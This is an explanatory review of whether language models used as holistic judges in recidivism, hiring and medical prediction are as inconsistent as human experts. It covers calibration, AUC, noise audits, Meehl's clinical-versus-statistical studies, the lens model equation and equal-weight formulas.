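# Language Models as Holistic Judges in High-Stakes Prediction: Consistency, Calibration and Accuracy against Simple Statistical Models

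## Holistic judgment, formulas and language models: the basic ideas

Holistic judgment is prediction by weighing all the facts of a case together, without a fixed rule. A doctor does this when she reads a chart and estimates whether the patient will survive the year, as does a judge assessing a defendant or a manager reading a CV. Psychologists often call it clinical judgment. They have compared it for about a century with simple formulas that use the same facts, and the formulas have usually done as well or better, as Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Part of the reason is that experts apply their judgment inconsistently. People now put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it matters whether those models are inconsistent in the same way.

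Suppose a 24-year-old man with three prior convictions is charged with felony grand theft, and a court wants to know how likely police are to arrest him again within two years. Each fact about him is a cue, and whether he is arrested again is the outcome. The outcome is a new arrest rather than a new crime because nobody has a record of the crimes that police never discover.

A probation officer reads the file, thinks of people she has supervised with similar records, and puts the chance at about two in three. She could explain her reasons, but she could not write down a procedure that would lead a colleague to the same number.

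A logistic regression is exactly such a procedure. It adds up the cues, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose a statistician has fitted one to several thousand past defendants, which means choosing the weights that bring the formula's probabilities as close as possible to what those defendants went on to do. The result might be:

z = 0.5 − 0.05 × age + 0.2 × prior convictions + 0.3 if the charge is a felony

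probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For this man z is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2, which gives 55%. A man of 44 with the same charge and record gets z = −0.8, or 31%. This is mechanical combination, in which a fixed rule is applied to the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer.

A language model receives the case as text. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, used a short paragraph that gave the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and in half of the runs also race. It ended with a yes-or-no question about whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The wording came from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who had earlier used it with paid online workers.

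In practice, a language model resembles the probation officer more than the regression, so it makes sense to test it as a holistic judge. Nobody wrote or fitted a rule for this outcome, nobody can read off the weight the model gives to age, and rewording the file may change the answer. The classification is not obvious, though, because a language model is a computer program and Recht treats "mechanical rule" and "algorithm" as synonyms.

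### Collecting facts and combining them

The old dispute between experts and formulas is only about how to combine data into a prediction. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that either method can use data from any source. A formula can therefore use observations that only an expert can make. In one study they describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides from cancer patients on nine features, and then either the pathologist or a formula could combine the nine ratings into a forecast of survival.

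Paul Meehl, the psychologist who framed the question in 1954, therefore held that a fair comparison must give both sides the same facts. If a doctor has examined the patient and the formula uses only the laboratory values, better predictions by the doctor prove little about which method combines information better, since somebody could have added her observations to the formula. Better predictions by the formula are still informative, because it used less information. The rule is harder to follow with language models, because a model may have been trained on a public dataset that includes the defendants in the test and their outcomes.

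The line between collecting information and combining it is also not always clear. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an overall impression should count as one more input or as an act of combining. For example, somebody who writes "seems remorseful" in a parole file has already weighed the prisoner's tone, posture and words. A language model that reads a whole file and outputs "yes" does the collecting and the combining in one step, though a user can also ask it only for the facts and combine them with a formula.

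### How a language model produces a prediction

Given a text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains that a model can be used for classification by giving it a text that the answer would complete and comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers. Mallari and colleagues ended their prompt with an unfinished sentence ending in "my answer would be", so that "yes" or "no" would come naturally next.

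Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes how the network gets from the text to an answer. Each of the network's several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the text, and later positions can draw on earlier ones. The answer comes from the final state at the last position. During this computation, "24" and "felony" shift the balance between "yes" and "no", but no line in the program holds a weight for age.

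A user can get a prediction out of this machinery in several ways, and they need not agree with one another.

The simplest method is to take the word the model writes as its answer. This gives only a decision, so a model that puts slightly more probability on "yes" than on "no" looks the same as one that puts almost all its probability on "yes". Sometimes the model refuses to answer, and Mallari and colleagues had to count refusals as a separate kind of answer.

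Another way is to read the probabilities of the answer tokens. Say the model assigns 0.48 to "yes" and 0.32 to "no", with the remaining 0.20 spread over other ways to begin a reply. Dividing 0.48 by 0.80 gives a score of 0.60. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) computes its risk score for hospital patients this way, and warns that the division does not make the score a calibrated risk. The 0.60 is the probability that the model writes "yes" rather than "no". Only data on defendants can show whether 60% of those with this score come back to court. Some providers do not release these token probabilities.

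The user can also ask the model to state a probability. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) points out that this works with any model that writes text and resembles how people express doubt. The model writes "60%" token by token, as it writes any other phrase, so the figure need not come from a calculation of risk.

A language model can make these judgments zero-shot, meaning that the user gives it only instructions, with no solved examples and no training on the task. The regression, by contrast, is fitted to several thousand solved cases. A zero-shot model therefore has no information about whether the defendants come from a county where half reoffend or one where a tenth do. One score cannot in general be right for several populations at once, so Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, name the population in the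 prompt before they describe the person.

Answers vary mainly because of sampling, in which the software draws the next token at random in proportion to the computed probabilities. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.4, two runs on the same defendant will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A setting called temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 0.6 becomes 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

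Temperature 0 is an imperfect fix for inconsistency. Some models do not offer it, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had to run one of its models at an enforced 1.0. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee identical answers. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This alters the results slightly, enough to change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Even when temperature 0 works perfectly, it hides close calls, because a defendant whose "yes" has a probability of 0.51 gets "yes" every time, just like one at 0.99.

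### Consistency, discrimination and calibration

Consistency is how often a judge gives the same answer to the same case on different occasions. If the probation officer judges ten files in March and the same ten in October, and her yes-or-no answers match on eight, her agreement with herself is 80%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because an officer who tossed a coin for every file would match herself on about five. Unwanted variation of this sort is called noise. The regression has no noise, provided the clerk enters the same facts each time.

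Discrimination is the ability to tell cases that will have the outcome from cases that will not. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher score than a random case without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defendants who reoffended had scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three who did not had 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender, and the reoffender has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, can mislead when the outcome is rare. In one set of defendants used in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), 11% were rearrested for a violent crime, so a judge who answered "no" for all of them would be right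 89% of the time.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a judge is calibrated, about 20% of the people given a 20% probability will have the outcome. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport's old objection that any one delinquent is either certain to offend again or certain not to, whatever the group's average. Allport may be right, but calibration describes only the group. Two calibrated formulas can therefore give the same man different probabilities, for instance if one uses only his age and the other also uses his criminal record.

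The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between predicted and actual outcomes. The calculation sorts the predictions into groups of similar value (Cruz and colleagues use ten bands of equal width), compares the predicted number of outcomes with the actual number in each group, adds up the absolute differences and divides by the number of people. If a judge gives ten defendants a 20% risk of reoffending and three reoffend, the difference is 1, because the judge predicted two. If the judge gives another ten a 60% risk and four reoffend, the difference is 2, because the judge predicted six. The ECE is then 3/20, or 0.15. It does not show whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low, and with groups this small, much of it could be due to chance. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and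 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

A judge can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others. In a hypothetical group of twenty defendants, eight will reoffend. Three judges each estimate every defendant's risk of reoffending on Monday and again on Thursday, and the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is 40% or higher.

| Judge | Monday | Thursday | Same decision both days | AUC | ECE |
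|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same high figure | 90% for all | 90% for all | 20 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ranks perfectly on a drifting scale | 30% for reoffenders, 10% for the rest | 95% for reoffenders, 80% for the rest | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.34, then 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin for each defendant | 35% or 45% | 35% or 45% | about 10 of 20 | about 0.5 | about 0.05 |

The coin-tosser does well on calibration only because both figures are close to the true average of 40%. A judge who said exactly 40% every time would have an ECE of zero but would be no help in choosing whom to detain. However, a perfectly calibrated judge who gives different people different figures must be distinguishing between their risks to some degree. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, therefore set two separate requirements for models that put risks into words. The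 wording must be identical for identical inputs, and it must match the size of the risk.

### What it would mean to inherit human inconsistency

The claim that language models inherit the inconsistency of human judges can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The word "inconsistency" itself has different meanings. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), it means that two ratings of the same case don't fit together, not that a judge gives a different answer on another day.

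On the most literal reading, a model's answers vary from one occasion to the next, as people's do. The causes would be quite different, such as the temperature setting in a model and fatigue in a person, so this would be a similarity more than something the model inherited from people. Researchers can test for it by running the same case many times with nothing changed and counting how often the answer changes, ideally alongside people who judge the same cases twice. Changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the facts, tests for a related weakness.

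A model may also pick up biases from its training text, along with the weights people give to different cues. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that is repeatedly trained on "The professor said that he" and comes to associate professors with men. It could learn what a dangerous defendant looks like in the same way, from news reports, court opinions and crime novels. Such a model could overrate the seriousness of the charge in every case and still be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal the bias. Researchers have to vary one cue at a time, or fit a weighted sum to the model's answers, and compare the weights with those that people use and those that the outcomes support. The lens model, a method from psychology, does this for human judges.

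Finally, developers may train a model on past human decisions as if they were the correct answers. Suppose judges detained 60 of 100 past defendants who closely resembled the 24-year-old man and released the other 40, simply because different judges saw such cases differently. Training on those decisions pushes the model's probability of "detain" towards 0.6. At temperature 1, the model would reproduce the judges' disagreement from run to run. At temperature 0, it would answer "detain" every time, which would remove the disagreement from its answers but keep any mistake that most of the judges shared. Its probability of 0.6 would also be well calibrated to the judges' decisions, even if only 30 of the 100 defendants would have reoffended.

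Detecting this requires comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, because a model that copied human mistakes would score well against human decisions. Mallari and colleagues measure a model's agreement with those online workers separately from its accuracy against arrest records. Another approach is to compare the same model before and after the training in question, as Laubrock does with saved copies from successive stages. A model used zero-shot could still inherit human mistakes, since developers turn nearly every model into a chat assistant by training it to imitate example dialogues, and often to produce answers that people prefer. But few of those examples are likely to be about defendants, so the concern is greatest where a court, hospital or employer trains a model on its own past decisions.

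## How human experts have compared with simple formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl published a tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, in which experts and a formula had tried to predict the same outcomes. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's descriptions of several of the studies. *The Holistic Judgment Conceit*, by the blogger Cremieux, breaks the tally down into eleven wins for formulas, eight ties and one win for the experts, which came from a statistical mistake in the original paper. In 1965 Meehl counted newer studies and found 33 wins for formulas, 17 ties and one loss, which also came from a mistake.

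In one of the ties, the experts only matched the formula despite having much more information. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation based on an earlier group of students. Counselors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. Among the 73 men, the correlation between predicted and actual grades (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.35 for the counselors and 0.45 for the equation. Among the 89 women, it was 0.69 for the counselors and 0.70 for the equation. Gaps of that size could be due to chance.

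In the oldest study, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 1,000 Illinois parole cases and gave each man one point for each of 21 favorable factors he had, such as having held a job. Meehl and Recht report different accuracy figures for this score. According to Meehl, it was right about 76% of the men it marked as likely to succeed and 69% of those it marked as likely to fail. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one prison psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for another. Recht gives 86% and 51% for the score. Neither psychiatrist beats the score at both kinds of prediction on either set of figures. The psychiatrists could also call a hard case doubtful, while the score had to judge everyone.

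Meehl was more cautious about these comparisons than his reputation suggests. Nearly all of the studies he reviewed were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and he thought it too early to generalize further. Some of the studies tested an equation on the same data used to set its weights, which overstates its accuracy. He also knew little about how skilled the experts were.

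In another of Meehl's studies, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by margins that chance could explain. A defender of expertise could argue that the fair comparison is with the best counselors, not the average one. But some counselors would do best by luck even if all were equally skilled, so one would have to follow those three for longer to learn whether they had any special skill. Counselors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation.

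William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. As Recht summarizes the results, formulas were clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two sides were close in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Recht takes "clearly" to mean a gap of five percentage points, but Grove and colleagues used a threshold nearer nine or ten, so some of the results counted as close include a sizeable difference. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues had similar results, with 52% of 48 comparisons favoring formulas, 38% close and 10% favoring experts.

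### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities usually collect several scores on each applicant and then have to combine them. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) measured how much accuracy is lost when people do this by judgment instead of with a formula. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. With one possible exception, the experts could see everything the formulas used, and they often had more information. The table gives the average correlation between the prediction and the later outcome.

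| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the correlation between prediction and outcome is more than 50% higher for the formula than for the experts. Suppose two applicants are chosen at random. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the applicant with the higher prediction turns out to be the better worker about 65% of the time with the formula and 59% with the experts, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The formula still gets about a third of pairs wrong.

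The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, for whom the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. This small group helps explain the near tie in the last row.

Some of these wins are inflated, because weights fitted to a small sample work better on that sample than on the next one. One formula reached 0.78 on a group of only 35 people. Kuncel and colleagues reduced such figures to correct for this. Their strictest correction removed the formula's lead on two of the outcomes, but did not put the experts ahead on either. In eight of the samples, the formula had no fitted weights and simply weighted every score equally, and it beat the experts in all eight.

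*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) tested how hiring managers' judgments change when they see the results of unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks each candidate whatever comes to mind. In the first study, 132 people responsible for hiring looked at pairs of airline ticketing agents and guessed which of the two had the better performance rating from a supervisor. Everyone saw the agents' scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw a rating from an unstructured interview. Those who saw the interview rating were more confident but picked the better agent less often.

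Cremieux attributes this to the weights participants used. The intelligence score should have had the most weight but never got much more than a quarter of it, while participants relied heavily on the interview rating, which predicted almost nothing. Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone* describes a later study in which undergraduates bet points on their forecasts, and those who saw interview ratings lost more of their bets.

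The airline had hired all of these agents and had turned away anyone with the lowest interview rating, so the experiment can't show whether interviews help to screen out hopeless applicants. It shows only that the rating misled people about the applicants who were hired. Another limit is that the participants never met the agents.

In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson report that people predicted students' grades less accurately with an interview than without one. Some participants did the interviewing themselves, and they were just as confident in their impressions when the student gave random answers. Participants said they would prefer an interview with random answers to no interview.

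### How inconsistent experts are

None of this directly shows that experts apply their judgment unevenly. Measuring that requires giving several experts the same case, or one expert the same case twice.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes testing how much specialists at an insurance company disagreed about the same cases. The researchers wrote up routine, realistic cases, such as a financial firm that wants insurance against fraud, and 50 specialists each put a price on them. The researchers measured the noise between two specialists as the difference between their prices divided by the average of the two. The median difference was 55% for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide payouts, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your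 company*. At 55%, one underwriter might ask for $10,000 and another for $17,600. When Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they would expect between experts, the median answer was 10%.

Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* describes similar results from the same calculation at two financial firms, where the average differences were 48% and 60%, although the executives had expected 5% to 10%. Criminal sentences also vary widely. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

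In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls this kind of variation system noise, meaning unwanted differences between people who ought to be interchangeable. An underwriter may charge more than her colleagues for everything (level noise) and be unusually wary of one type of client (pattern noise), yet still give the same answer to the same file next month. If her answer changes, that is occasion noise, which an audit cannot separate from the rest when each person sees each case only once.

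Studies measure occasion noise by having experts judge the same material twice, either after a delay or without knowing they have seen it before. In a well-known example, pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies on two occasions, and their first and second ratings correlated at only 0.61. Kahneman and three co-authors give this example in the 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article that introduced the noise audit.

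Experts seem to be more consistent when they judge one feature at a time. Meehl describes a study in which skilled readers reliably rated specific features of clients' first interviews from written records. A crude formula that combined those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same readers made overall predictions from the same interviews, they didn't agree with one another and did no better than chance. Such failures come partly from inconsistency and may also come from bad weighting, and the psychologists Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes later found ways to tell the two apart.

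### When a formula should win

Recht argues that the formulas did well because Meehl set up a contest they could hardly lose. The question has a short list of possible answers, such as "rearrested" or "not rearrested". Both sides get the same facts, in a form that a machine can read, and are judged by their average performance over many cases.

Suppose that police rearrest 55 of 100 defendants whose files are identical to that of the 24-year-old man with three prior convictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Predicting 55% for all 100 defendants gives a score of 0.25. A probation officer who predicts 80% for fifty of them and 30% for the other fifty, depending on her mood that day, also has an average prediction of 55%, but her expected score is 0.31.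 Because the files are identical, she cannot use them to tell which defendants are more likely to be rearrested, and any departure from 55% makes her score worse on average.

Recht proves that, whatever scoring rule the two sides agree on, the best prediction for a person depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same data. With the Brier score, the best prediction is that frequency itself.

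In real life nobody knows the 55% in advance, so a formula has to estimate it from past cases. This works only if there are enough cases and the future resembles the past. Recht thinks the future often doesn't. Populations change, formulas lose accuracy, and medical risk scores may stay in use for decades after they have gone out of date. Kuncel and colleagues take the opposite view about hiring. They point out that what makes a good manager has barely changed in decades, and that a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat wrong, as long as each has the right sign. Both could be right, since a hospital's mix of patients may well change faster than a manager's job.

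Meehl never claimed that formulas should handle everything. He thought that open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient, needed a clinician.

### What experts can add

The probation officer could beat the 55% if she knew something missing from the files. Suppose she has met all 100 men, and 40 of the 50 she gave 80% are rearrested, but only 15 of the other 50. Her score is then 0.185, much better than the formula's 0.25.

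Meehl gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. Based on a table of past Fridays, he will probably go this week too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions. But he insisted that someone track how often experts are right when they overrule the table, and that people ignore them if they do worse than the table would have.

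*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether experts have information of this kind. The researchers applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit or discharge each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula for the same decision, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and sex. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient went on to need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted in that time.

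The doctors did slightly better than the formula when the two caught the same share of serious cases. The doctors were trying to avoid sending home anyone who was seriously ill, so they admitted 86% of patients and caught 99% of the serious cases. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 0 also caught 99%, but it discharged only 19% of the patients who could safely go home, while the doctors discharged 24%. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it caught only 73% of the serious cases.

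Doctors may have known something that the nine facts left out. A formula that uses only those facts must give the same prediction to two patients with identical values. If doctors tend to admit the one who turns out to be seriously ill, they must be using other information. Unfortunately, the 2,893 patients in this part of the analysis fell into 669 groups with identical values, and most groups had only a handful of people.

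The researchers' solution was to form larger groups in which the patients do differ, though in no way that a chosen family of formulas can make use of. They chose small decision trees, which sort patients with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row. Write X for the facts about a patient and Y for the outcome. A group S is "indistinguishable" if, for every formula f in the family,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

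where α is a small number and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group the formulas are almost useless, so whatever the doctor's judgment contributes is extra. Alur and colleagues prove that a straight line fitted to the expert's predictions within the group has a lower mean squared error than any formula in the family. The improvement is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, minus 2α.

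This produced seven groups. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions still tracked who became seriously ill within groups that the decision trees could not split further. The doctors apparently had extra information, but it helped little on average. Adding their decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

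Extra information may be more useful if hospitals ask for it only where it helps. The researchers looked at a policy that leaves the decision to the doctor in one of the seven groups and automates it in the other six. The policy automates 86% of decisions and cuts needless admissions from 77% to 54% of the patients who could have gone home. But it catches only 97.4% of serious cases, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines.

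The study leaves open whether a formula could have used the information the doctors had. Larger trees might have got more out of the nine facts, and a formula with access to the rest of the patient's record might have got more still. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, so machines can use a much wider range of data than in 1954. A model that reads the notes could in principle use anything in them that led a doctor to admit a patient, but not what the doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

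## How to separate inconsistency from poor weighting

A judge can be inaccurate because she gives the facts the wrong weights, or because she has roughly the right weights in mind but applies them unevenly. Accuracy alone can't show which problem she has, and the remedies differ. Averaging several of her predictions for the same case helps with uneven weighting but doesn't correct wrong weights.

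Psychologists separate inconsistency from poor weighting with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s. In this model, a judge predicts an outcome from cues related to it. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the judge's predictions and another to the real outcomes, then compare the two. Ledyard Tucker expressed this comparison as a single equation in 1964, and *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) used the equation to pool five decades of studies.

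### The lens model equation

Suppose a hiring manager predicts the job performance of several hundred applicants from three cues: a work-sample score, a test score and an interview rating. The company hires everyone and later measures their performance. Call the measured performance Ye and her prediction Ys (for "environment" and "subject"), and rescale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her accuracy, r, is the correlation between Ye and Ys, which equals their covariance after rescaling.

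A statistician now fits one regression to performance and another to the manager's predictions, using the same cues in both. Each regression splits its target into a weighted sum of the cues (Ŷ) and a remainder (ε):

Ye = Ŷe + εe

Ys = Ŷs + εs

A regression chooses its weights so that the remainder has no correlation with any cue, and so none with any weighted sum of the cues. Multiplying out the covariance of Ye and Ys gives four terms, and this makes two of them zero:

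r = Cov(Ŷe, Ŷs) + Cov(εe, εs)

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Ŷe is Re, the correlation between performance and the best weighted sum of the cues. The variances of Ŷe and εe add up to 1, so the standard deviation of εe is √(1 − Re²). The same goes for the manager's predictions, with Rs in place of Re. If G is the correlation between the two weighted sums and C the correlation between the two remainders, the result is

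r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the cues can predict performance, whoever is judging. G is how well the manager's weights match the right ones, and Rs is how steadily she applies them. C covers what the weighted sums miss. It is above zero if she knows something useful not among the cues, or reacts correctly to combinations of cues that a weighted sum cannot express. When C is zero, accuracy is G × Re × Rs.

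Suppose C is zero and Re is 0.6, which is generous, since the formulas for job performance that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed averaged 0.44. The manager weights the cues well (G = 0.9) but inconsistently (Rs = 0.7), so her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. A colleague weights them poorly (G = 0.5) but very consistently (Rs = 0.95), and his accuracy is 0.29. Anyone who checked only for consistency would choose the colleague. A formula that applied the manager's own weights to every applicant would score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, not far below the 0.60 of the best weights, while one that applied the colleague's weights would score only 0.30.

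Weights have to be badly wrong to bring G down to 0.5. Suppose the three cues are uncorrelated, the work sample deserves twice the weight of the test, and the interview rating predicts nothing. The right weights are then 2, 1 and 0. Somebody who mixes up the work sample and the test, with weights of 1, 2 and 0, still has a G of 0.80. Weights of 1, 1 and 2, which rely mostly on the interview, give

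G = (2×1 + 1×1 + 0×2) / (√5 × √6) = 0.55

Researchers usually call Rs consistency, but it measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's predictions, so it can be below 1 even if the judge never changes an answer. For example, a manager might recommend only applicants who pass both of two tests, where half pass each test and the results are unrelated. He always gives the same answer to the same file, yet his Rs is 0.82, because no weighted sum can fully reproduce a rule that requires both. We could tell this from inconsistency only by giving him the same files again.

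### Formulas fitted to the judge

The formula that scored 0.54 is a model of the judge. Such a model can be built from the judge's past predictions, without knowing the outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether these models are more accurate than the people they imitate. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had seen 861 psychiatric patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of one or the other.

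Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the formula agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31, because the questionnaire predicted the diagnosis only moderately well (Re = 0.46) and the psychologists' weights differed noticeably from the best ones (G = 0.68). When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists 72% of the time, so the gain did not come from testing the formulas on the ratings used to build them.

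Subtracting the judge's accuracy from G × Re shows when to expect a gain:

gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

If Rs is 1, the gain is zero, because the formula only repeats what the judge already does. If C is large enough, the formula is worse than the judge, because it discards everything the judge knows beyond the weighted sum. For the hiring manager, the break-even value of C is 0.28. At one of the seven hospitals and clinics that supplied the patients in Goldberg's study, the formulas averaged 0.13 and the psychologists 0.20. C was 0.19 there, more than double its value for all patients together, and G was only 0.24, so the formulas preserved few good weights.

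Making a judge more consistent also gains nothing when the judge's weights are useless. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which pathologists rated nine features of cancer biopsies. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived, although a regression on the nine features did predict survival. A formula fitted to the overall ratings did no better than the pathologists, according to the figures in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016).

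### Equal weights

Goldberg and others, including Dawes at first, thought these formulas worked because they extracted the expert's knowledge and left out the inconsistency. Dawes later pointed out that if the expert's weights matter, a formula that uses them should beat one with random weights. He and Bernard Corrigan tested this by generating 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several earlier studies. They kept only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favor. They also tried weighting every cue equally.

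The table shows the average correlation with the outcome. The regression in the last column was fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
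| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights in the first two rows and better in the other two. Apparently the experts' main contribution was knowing which cues to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Equal weights did better still, because an equal-weight formula is in effect the average of all the random ones, and averaging cancels their separate errors.

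Equal weights work because a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat wrong, as Kuncel and colleagues pointed out. If two cues are uncorrelated, a sum that weights them 2 and 1 correlates at 0.80 with a sum that weights them 1 and 2. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as test scores often do, the two sums correlate at 0.93.

Giving a cue the wrong sign can ruin the formula, and so can adding cues without first putting them on the same scale. If raw exam scores of up to 800 were added to grade averages of up to 4, the grades would have almost no influence. The sign matters in one of Dawes's examples, in which 27 people recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. The rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated 0.40 with how happy they said their relationship was, while neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

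Equal weights also lose their advantage over regression when there is plenty of data. Dawes estimates that a regression needs 15 to 20 past cases per cue before it does better than equal weights on new cases. Equal weights predicted better in the two studies of grades, which had 90 students and ten cues, but the regression predicted much better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 cues. Equal weights would also do badly if one cue mattered far more than the others. With five uncorrelated cues, only one of which predicts anything, the equal-weight formula has a G of just 0.45.

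Dawes knew of one published case in which formulas fitted to judges seemed to predict worse than the judges themselves. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and predicted which would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers predicted 74% of the firms correctly and the formulas 72%. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which a weighted sum handles poorly. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers they were fitted to. Comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities gave the right prediction for 80% of the firms.

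### Averages over many studies

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.) The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, with G averaging 0.81, Rs 0.80, Re 0.79 and C only 0.05. Formulas fitted to the judges' own judgments would have averaged 0.64. The results varied considerably with expertise.

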